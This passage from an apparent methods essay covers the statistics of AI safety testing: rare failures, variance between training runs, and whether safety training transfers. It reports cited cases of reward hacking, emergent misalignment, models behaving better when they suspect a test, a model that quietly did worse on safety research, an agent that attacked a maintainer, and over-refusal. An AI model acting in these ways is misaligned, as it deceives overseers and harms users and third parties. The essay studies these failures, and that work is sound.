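OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate could still happen about 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their extra share, which is importance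 sampling applied to prompts instead of responses. This would still miss failures that depend on a tool or feature that no old conversation uses.

### Failures nobody has defined

All these methods need someone to specify where the prompts come from and which responses count as failures. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. They first had to choose a readability formula, which can be used to detect an unusually difficult story but not a cruel story in simple words.

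Replaying conversations comes closest to overcoming this problem, because OpenAI also runs an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that this search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one fairly common behaviour. The search could detect a new behaviour only if it appeared in at least about 0.003% of responses, or one in 33,000, which is several times the rate of the rarest known kind of failure they can measure. Once the search finds a new behaviour, someone still has to define it before estimating its rate.

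The developer with 500 clean refusals could estimate each prompt's elicitation probability and use the estimates to forecast the highest probability among 50,000 prompts from the same source. This might reveal a serious risk that the test missed. But if the judge counts any response that opens with a refusal as safe, the forecast will leave out responses that refuse and then give the instructions anyway.

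## How many training runs does a claim need?

The last two sections dealt with a single finished model. For a claim about the method or dataset used to train that model, each training run counts as one observation, and the developer has only one. Testing the same model on 10,000 more prompts would measure its behaviour more precisely, but would still give a poor estimate of the average behaviour of models trained the same way.

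### Two sources of error

Suppose a researcher carries out a training method $R$ times, tests each model on $n$ fresh prompts and averages the failure rates. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{Rn}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the true failure rate across runs, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a failure rate $p$. The number of prompts appears only in the second term, so testing on more prompts does not reduce the first.

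In an invented example, the average failure rate is 20% and the spread between runs is 5 percentage points. A single result then has a standard deviation of 40 points.

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while dividing the original 1,000 prompts among five models halves it. If all five models answer the same 1,000 prompts, the prompts' shared difficulty doesn't average out, and the error could rise from 2.3 to at most 2.6. For the first row, most papers would report an error bar of about ±2.5 points at 95% confidence, which accounts only for the choice of prompts. That is reasonable for a claim about that model, but for a claim about the method, the error bar should be about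 ±10 points.

Comparing two methods takes more runs again. If $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected, each method needs about

$$R = 2\left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, provided that each model gets enough prompts to make the second source of error negligible. With a spread of 5 points, 80% power and a test that allows for a difference in either direction ($z_\alpha = 1.96$), that means 16 runs per method to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. It is easy to put the spread between prompts into this formula by mistake, because that is the only spread a single run provides.

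### A hundred copies of BERT

The spread between runs depends heavily on what the test measures. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. On an ordinary test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average.

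The researchers then used a harder test, with pairs in which the subject and object swap places, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Neither sentence follows from the other, but a model that has learned to look for shared words will answer that one does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies. Depending on the random seed, a researcher with a single copy might have concluded that BERT ignores word order or that it has partly learned to use it.

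This is the earlier problem of two rules that fit the training data about equally well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that there are many solutions that training favours equally, so chance determines which one a run reaches. The copies behaved fairly consistently in five of the six main categories of the harder test, so large differences between runs can be confined to one part of a model's behaviour, where an ordinary test won't reveal them.

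D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training source. They repeated the training with different seeds, checked that the models scored similarly on the ordinary test, and compared them on stress tests of particular behaviours. They found underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

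Some failures would occur in every training run. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so a second run would probably have learned to use it too. Repeating the training exposes behaviour that varies by chance between runs, but not a mistake that every run learns from the data.

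Reward models are underspecified as well. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found that their accuracy was similar on familiar data, but they diverged on data from a different source. Those built on different pretraining runs agreed least. Language models optimised against different reward models from this set would learn to give different answers.

However, some of the spread in scores is noise from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With an unlimited test set, these would have been 0.21 and 2.08 by the paper's estimate. More than 90% of the variance in the smaller model's scores therefore came from the limited size of the test set, and a researcher who relied on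 the 0.80 figure would have planned far too many runs.

### Reruns of newer models

Language model results still depend on the random seed, as they did with BERT. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) found significant variation across seeds on standard language benchmarks, both in overall scores and in answers to individual questions.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme of many comparisons, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap reflects chance, because the models' answers were partly random.

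Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so any single run would have led to the right main conclusion. Fraser and colleagues also found that the Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a higher temperature, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have suggested the opposite. They note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost.

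In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training datasets. They then trained one configuration of a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The test's sampling error was ±3.4 points, and they describe the variation between runs as roughly twice as large. The reruns overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They could not afford the roughly 11 runs per method needed to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, or the roughly 40 needed for a 3.2-point effect.

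Noise of this size can also hide a real effect. In the same project, a model trained on about 62,600 reasoning examples scored 69.5%. Models trained on a quarter of those examples scored 69.5% when the quarter had the best-structured reasoning and 69.0% when it was random. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that selecting the data makes no difference. But if the spread is 4.4 points, as in their three reruns, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 6 points. The true difference could be 10 points in either direction, so the similar scores are weak evidence that a quarter of the data is enough.

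Other behaviours of the three reruns varied by very different amounts. All three models reasoned in Greek almost without exception, while the share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. A developer therefore can't measure the spread for one behaviour and assume it for another. (Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the use of Greek was already at its maximum, which leaves little room for variation.)

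The apparent effect of a larger dataset can come entirely from the random seed. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition team trained one model at each of four dataset sizes, and more examples seemed to help. The team then repeated the training with three new seeds, without changing the examples at each size. Going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples had changed the score by 0.014 with the original seed. With the new seeds, it changed the score by at most 0.005, and not always in the same direction. The best size was 2,600 for one new seed, 2,348 for another and 2,000 for the third. The small steps in the earlier learning curves could also come from the seed.

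A statistically significant result within a single run doesn't establish what the training objective does. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times with the same objective and measured effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant when compared with that run's own controls. Those tests correctly established that each model had an effect, but the three runs provide only three observations of what the objective does, and the effects differed in sign.

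### Large effects need few runs

Not every study needs dozens of runs. *DACE* (2026), which trains a model to resist an attacker that improves alongside it, repeated the training with three seeds on one 7-billion-parameter model. The main safety gains were ten to a hundred times as large as the spread between seeds, so three seeds were enough to establish them for that model. The methods also differed in how often the models complied with harmless requests, but those differences were within the noise, and the paper treats them that way.

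Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is a good example of an analysis that treats each training run as one data point. They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests to teach a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to reward hack, which also made it more broadly misaligned. They hoped to prevent this broader effect by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. Instead, four runs with the documents had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than five runs without them (0.25 to 0.36).

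The researchers calculated the error bars in their main chart by treating each evaluation sample as an observation, which they acknowledge can understate the variation between runs. So they reduced each run to a single score and used a permutation test. If the documents made no difference, any four of the nine runs would be equally likely to have the four highest scores. There are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine, and only one gives a difference as large as the one observed, so $p = 1/126$, or about 0.008.

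The same counting gives the minimum number of runs this test needs. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs between the methods, so the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even complete separation between the methods would miss the usual 5% threshold. With four runs per method, the $p$-value can be as low as 0.03. With one run per method, the test can't provide any evidence.

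### When every run succeeds

Suppose the developer repeats the fine-tuning five times with different seeds, and all five models refuse all 500 test prompts. The 2,500 refusals come from only five models, so the developer can't validly pool them and use the rule of three to put the method's failure rate below 0.12%.

A safer approach is to set a standard in advance, such as no failures in 500 prompts, and call a run good if its model meets that standard. If a share $q$ of the method's runs are bad, the probability of five good runs in a row is $(1-q)^5$. This equals 0.05 when $q = 0.45$, so after five good runs, up to 45% of the method's runs could still be bad at 95% confidence.

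| Good runs, with no bad ones | Upper limit on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The limit is harsh because it counts each run only as good or bad. If five models had failure rates between 1.8% and 2.2%, most people would doubt, usually with good reason, that nearly half of all runs do much worse. That inference assumes failure rates vary smoothly around an average, but some methods may work well most of the time and occasionally produce a much worse model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos thought their low score looked more like one of these occasional failures than ordinary variation, with perhaps one run in three going wrong. A method that went wrong that often would still produce five good runs in a row 13% of the time.

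### The cost of another run

One training run is enough to support a claim about the model it produced. The 0.6% limit from 500 clean responses holds for the tested model however lucky its training run was, and a copy of BERT that did well on swapped sentences is no worse because other copies did badly. A developer of a leading model could therefore argue that one run is enough, because training costs far too much to repeat and customers will use only one model. But one run isn't enough to support a claim about the dataset, and the limit no longer applies once the developer retrains the released model with a few corrections, because that is a new run.

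*SHARD* (2026), a study of a safety training method, could not afford to retrain all its models with several seeds. The researchers instead collected five sets of answers from models they had already trained, and found little variation. They acknowledge that this "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining". New answers from the same models can reduce only the second term in the variance formula.

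Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples takes far less compute than pretraining, though, so the developer in the invented example could easily repeat it 20 times from the same pretrained model. Those runs would be enough to support a claim about fine-tuning that model on those examples, but not a claim about fine-tuning next year's pretrained model.

The best evidence on what such reruns miss comes from Chang and colleagues, who gave the same safety training to 150 small models, using 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training seeds per run. About half of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks was associated with the pretraining dataset, a third with the pretraining run and a fifth with the safety-training seed. These shares are rough, but taken at face value they imply that repeating the safety training five times on one pretrained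 model would remove only about 30% of the variance that remains once the pretraining dataset is fixed. Using five separate pretraining runs, with one round of safety training each, would remove 80%.

The pretraining run also affected which jailbreaks worked. Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984), but the correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining runs differed.

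Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found something similar for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two datasets, with three seeds each, and measured 32 biases. The seed caused some variation, but the overall pattern of biases followed the pretrained model more closely than the fine-tuning data. A pattern that barely changes between fine-tuning runs may therefore come mainly from the pretrained model rather than the fine-tuning data.

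### What smaller runs can stand in for

Developers can also repeat the whole procedure on a smaller model and assume that the spread between runs carries over. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did a version of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on synthetic documents about what an automated grader rewards, then measured how far the models' behaviour followed the documents. They fine-tuned 36 models for each of four stages of o3's training, with one run per setting. To check that single runs were reliable, they repeated one setting five times on the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. By the end of training, the five models showed the measured behaviour in 82% to 86% of responses, a four-point range that is small compared with the paper's typical effects of 30 to 60 points.

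Each of those five rates comes from 200 to 245 responses. Five identical models tested that way would typically differ by about 6 points, so the reruns showed no variation beyond the noise of the test. The reruns probably understate the true spread, because any two of the five training sets shared more than 80% of their documents, and they used an earlier version of the recipe. But the effects are large enough to stand out even if runs vary more than this. If the true standard deviation between runs were 5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 7 points, and a 30-point effect would still be more than four times that.

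For smaller effects, using a smaller model to estimate how much results will vary between runs is risky. In the paraphrase experiment, the larger BERT's results varied ten times as much between runs as the smaller one's, so a developer who used the smaller model to choose the number of runs would have needed about a hundred times as many for the larger one.

An effect may not appear at a smaller scale. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds, to see which developed emergent misalignment. Only two did so on both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Repeated runs on a small model could all have missed the problem. Three other models showed a significant effect on only one seed, so a single run could have given either answer. The seeds disagreed less than this suggests, since the effect was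 in the same direction both times. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, on a scale of 0 to 10.

Small reruns are most useful for finding out whether a method is unstable. If five runs on a small model give very different results, the developer has good reason to doubt a single expensive run. The expensive run could still be unusual even if the small runs give similar results.

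Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Running each setting of a larger experiment twice and pooling the differences within the pairs can give a more precise estimate without many repeats of any one setting. Ten pairs with the same estimate of 4.4 points would narrow the interval to about 3.1 to 7.7, if the spread is similar in every setting.

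Experiments that vary several things at once can also provide repetition. In the Greek project, only one effect on accuracy survived, a 6.9-point difference between two kinds of training recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it from 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave $p = 0.0008$.

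## Does safety training carry over to situations unlike its training data?

Safety training often carries over to new situations, at least in part. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, it improved models' behaviour in settings far from the training data. Other models refused harmful requests in English but complied in another language, or misbehaved when they worked as agents. There is rarely any evidence that too little safety data caused these failures.

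### One benchmark is close to one observation

Suppose the developer with 1,000 refusals tests the model on 10,000 requests from one benchmark and sees no failures. The model's failure rate on such requests is then below 0.03%. But every request is a single message in much the same style, so the test doesn't cover how long conversations or coding tasks differ. The 10,000 responses therefore provide little more evidence about new settings than a single response would. The divergence bound from learning theory has a similar implication, because adding examples from one source doesn't make that source more similar to another.

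The formula for training runs also works here, with kinds of situation in place of runs. If a tester picks $S$ kinds of situation at random and uses $n$ prompts from each, the variance of the average failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{situation}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{Sn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{situation}}$ is the standard deviation of the true failure rate across kinds of situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails 10% of the time on average, with a spread of 8 points between kinds of situation. Testing it on 10,000 prompts from one kind gives a standard error of 8 points. Testing it on 50 prompts from each of 20 kinds gives a standard error of 2 points, with a tenth as many prompts.

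Nobody has a list of all situations to sample from at random. Testers use the situations they can think of or those that have a benchmark, so even the 2 points is optimistic. If a model behaves well in 20 randomly chosen kinds of situation, we can say with 95% confidence that it behaves badly in at most 14% of all kinds, but that limit doesn't apply when a tester picks the 20 kinds by hand.

*aiXamine* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of a safety test and below 70 in three others, and suggests that safety training overfits to the scenarios it targets. That may be right, but the scores don't show which categories xAI trained on, and some categories may be harder than others.

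### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a broad test of transfer by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They had a language model write realistic conversations, each designed to test one of 15 traits in one of 12 domains. The traits include truthfulness, openness to correction and careful planning around risks, and the domains include health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the model cited earlier is real. Each conversation comes with criteria for a good answer, such as plainly retracting the claim, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that meet them.

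The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the trait model, they replaced 5% of that data with trait conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

The researchers measured transfer with 53 evaluations built separately from the trait data, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health advice. The trait model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

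Three variations help to explain the result.

| What replaced 5% of the standard data | Tested on | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trait conversations from all 12 domains | 53 evaluations | 44 better (30 significantly), 3 significantly worse |
| Trait conversations without health and science | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those of the full version |
| Health conversations only | 19 evaluations outside health | 17 better (14 significantly), 1 significantly worse |
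| Trait conversations, with rewards for general helpfulness | 10 evaluations | No significant improvement |

The health-only version is the best evidence of transfer. Training on good conduct in medical conversations raised the score on a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. The average gain over the 19 evaluations was 11.3 points. Narrow good examples produced broad good behaviour, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment. The version without health data is a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers removed health only from the 5%. OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training, so the model had probably already trained on medical questions, even though the trait rewards never covered them.

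The control with general rewards is the most relevant to the question of quantity. It used the same conversations in the same amount but with a different reward, and they had no detectable benefit. The paper reports the share of trait data but not the number of conversations, so it doesn't show how many a developer would need.

Some of the gain may come from refusing more often. The trait model refused in 23.9% of its responses on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. When neither model refused, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11.0 points on average. However, seven of those 20 test the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was 6.1 points, with almost no gain on the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning. More frequent refusals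 therefore don't explain the overall improvement, but they may explain much of any gain on those two kinds of test, where refusing may be the right response.

The trait model also became harder to push into bad behaviour. A prompt telling the models to give misleading medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait model's from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait model also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a model that had had no reinforcement learning, but the researchers acknowledge that any reinforcement learning might have had that effect.

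The error bars cover only the choice of test samples, and the paper reports no repeated runs. In a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues mention repeating the training procedure, but they mean the version without health and science data. If the baseline was an unlucky run, every comparison with it would look too good. This is a concern because the trait model scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on a software engineering test, a surprisingly large gain from training on conversations about honesty and fairness. The gain could be genuine, since a model that cheats less may solve more coding problems, but it could also be a chance difference between two runs.

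The control with general rewards is also reassuring, because it was a second run without trait rewards and its results were close to the baseline. But there were only three runs with trait rewards and two without. Even if all three runs with trait rewards beat both runs without them on some evaluation, that ordering would happen by chance one time in ten.

### How much evidence are 53 evaluations?

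Evaluations that measure similar things add less evidence than independent ones. If a training run happens to produce a slightly more honest model, the model's scores on many tests of deception will improve together.

Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how scores on 33 evaluations varied together across 13 OpenAI models. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. That sounds small, but over 53 evaluations it adds up. The formula for the effective sample size of similar prompts gives

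$$\frac{53}{1 + 52 \times 0.107} \approx 8$$

After an adjustment for the models' general ability, the average correlation falls to 0.063 and the effective number rises to about 12.

With 53 independent evaluations, chance would produce 44 or more improvements less than once in a million tries. With eight independent evaluations, about the same proportion is seven or more improvements, which chance would produce about one time in 28. These figures are rough because the correlations describe differences between released models, and the changes from a single training run may be more or less correlated.

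The researchers hypothesize that a few broad tendencies lie behind many kinds of good behaviour, so that training those tendencies improves everything that depends on them. The more true this is, the fewer independent observations the 53 evaluations provide. So far, the evaluations seem to have only a modest amount in common. When the researchers predicted how models would rank on each evaluation from the main pattern in the others, the average correlation between prediction and result was only 0.29. A developer whose model has improved on 44 evaluations has some reason to expect a gain on the next one, but would still need to run it.

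### Training against one benchmark or several

The number of situations tested is easier to interpret when an experiment covers separate failures, each with its own hidden test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes such an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would fix ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page).

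For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The top method beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods had no effect on those benchmarks, this result would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They generally reduced the failures in an automated audit, in which another model invents new scenarios and converses with the trained one.

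Some hidden benchmarks differed more than others from what the agents had worked on. For prompt injection, the agents worked on text tasks, while the hidden benchmark used an agent with tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of new games from a collection the agents were already using.

When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not transfer. For prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark they worked on, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, using three teams that each worked on a different benchmark and together trained 453 methods. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark. On the three scores that a team had not worked on, its winning method changed the average by no more than 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1.

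Some of the largest gains on a single benchmark came from refusing nearly everything. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Testing on several varied benchmarks makes it harder for a method to score well by exploiting just one.

The number of training examples seemed to matter much less. Chen and colleagues found a stated training-set size for 1,449 of the agents' methods. For seven of the ten failures, size and score were almost unrelated. The clearest exception was power seeking, where the lowest-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth used 530. The methods differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show what adding examples to a fixed method would do. The scores also come from the benchmarks the agents were working on, so the comparison is only indirect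 evidence about transfer.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is impressive for so few examples, but the early version had already been trained on some alignment data. Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 solutions against the same audit that produced the final score, so the score is a poor predictor of the model's behaviour in situations outside the audit.

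Success on small models also does not guarantee success on large ones. The Decoder describes an earlier experiment in which nine Claude agents did much better than human researchers at getting a weak model to teach a stronger one. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on its production models, the effect disappeared.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test as a test even when it looks nothing like the training data. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). To reduce covert actions, such as hiding or misreporting something relevant to the task, they taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason through written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from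 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Those effects are very large and extend across many scenarios. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Part of the fall may therefore appear only when a model thinks it is being checked. Adding more artificial scenarios would not remove this problem.

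Real conversations are a better check of whether training carries over. In the beneficial-trait experiment, 16 of the 53 evaluations used data from real use, and the trait model improved on 14 of them. The average gain across those 16 was 3.6 points, while the reported averages imply about 11.5 points for the other 37. The model may behave best when it recognises a test. Real conversations may also offer fewer chances to misbehave, which leaves less room for improvement.

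### Changes that tests in English miss

Language is convenient for studying transfer because researchers can put the same request in many languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages, with three seeds. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests in English and in the fine-tuning language.

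Testing Gemma-3-4B only in English would have missed an increase in harmful compliance after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in English barely changed how many harmful requests in English the model complied with, and fine-tuning in other languages generally lowered that number. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Other models showed different patterns. For example, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with more harmful requests in English whatever the fine-tuning language, but its compliance in the fine-tuning language rose for only half of the languages. Results for one language or model were therefore a poor guide to results for others.

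This experiment varied the language of the harmless data but did not change the original safety training. It didn't measure how much safety data the original models had in Portuguese or any other language, so it can't show whether more of it would have prevented the change.

The size of such changes also depends on the judge. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, again with three seeds. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% after, with no clear change in English. The Korean rise was about as large when they left Korean out of the training data, and the flagged share also rose by 11.7 percentage points in Thai, which was never in the training data.

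Three native Korean speakers then read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. All three confirmed that the model had become less safe in Korean, but they found a smaller rise in unsafe answers than the classifier had, at 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points compared with 14.1. The classifier also flagged more of the model's Korean answers to harmless questions than before, so part of the rise it measured came from a change in style.

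Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, a model often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge called many of these answers unsafe. The model had lost the ability to answer sensibly, which is a different problem from being willing to help with harm. When a model scores badly in a new setting, its answers are therefore worth reading in detail before anyone collects more safety data.

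In the Korean case, a small amount of safety data helped a lot. Nikkumbh and colleagues used 47 of the original model's own refusals, 13 of them in Korean, as a reference during fine-tuning. With SafeGrad, the method described earlier for keeping a safe model safe, the rise shrank from 12.7 points to 4.4. Mixing five copies of the same refusals into the training data reduced it further, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. By contrast, thousands of general safety examples did not reliably fix the data-sharing problem that Bakman and colleagues studied. The two problems are different, but these results give reason not to judge safety data by its quantity.

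### Two failures from 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October, describes replaying the scenario. The model attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

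So the model could judge correctly when answering a question and still not act on that judgement as an agent. A question-only test would have missed this failure, however many questions it contained. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

The amount of safety data used to train Claude Mythos 5 is not public, nor is the share that covered agents with internet access. The training may have included too few such situations, or other parts of the training may have rewarded finishing the task by any means. The incident is evidence that good behaviour did not carry over, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

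In November 2026, OpenAI reported a different kind of failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt described the work as safety research, and about 16% when the prompt called it capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap.

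OpenAI links the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring. It says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Perhaps the model's caution about harmful requests spread to research that resembles them, as in over-refusal, while its honesty did not extend to admitting the poor work. If so, training on more examples of refusing harmful requests could make the problem worse. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause, and the amount of safety data involved is not public.

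*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports case studies of leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. These case studies show that a failure can happen in a new kind of situation. Because the researchers looked for scenarios that would produce failures, the studies can't show what share of situations lead to one.

### How to test transfer

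A developer can test transfer directly by leaving whole domains or types of failure out of the training data and testing on them afterwards. The exclusion has to be thorough, because one example can belong to several categories. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that had no safety training. Some versions learned from 500 safety examples spread across many categories, and others from 500 examples about only harassment or only illegal acts. To keep the other categories new, the researchers removed overlapping examples, such as harassment that also involved weapons. The narrow training still made the models safer in the categories left out.

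Del Pinal and colleagues kept the number of examples at 500, so they could compare narrow and broad data fairly but couldn't say whether 5,000 narrow examples would do better than 500 broad ones. To answer that, a developer has to vary the training set's size and diversity separately. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does something similar. It first changes the amount of data while keeping the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts fixed, then changes the ratio while keeping the number of harmful prompts fixed. The same approach would work for varying the kinds of situation in the training data. The table gives invented failure rates for domains that the training data left out.

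| | Examples from 1 domain | Examples from 10 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 500 examples | 20% | 12% |
| 5,000 examples | 19% | 6% |

In these results, ten times as much data from one domain lowers the failure rate by only 1 point, while spreading the original 500 examples over ten domains lowers it by 8. Across ten domains, the same tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by a further 6 points. A developer who compared only the top left and bottom right cells might have attributed the whole 14-point improvement to the number of examples. Each cell needs several training runs, and every run should have the same number of updates.

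Testing on one held-out domain provides only one observation about transfer. With 12 domains like those in OpenAI's experiment, a developer could train 12 models, leaving out a different domain each time, and test each model on the domain excluded from its training. The results would not be fully independent, since any two training sets would share most of their domains, but they would show how much transfer varies across domains. Each test should also include harmless tasks to catch over-refusal.

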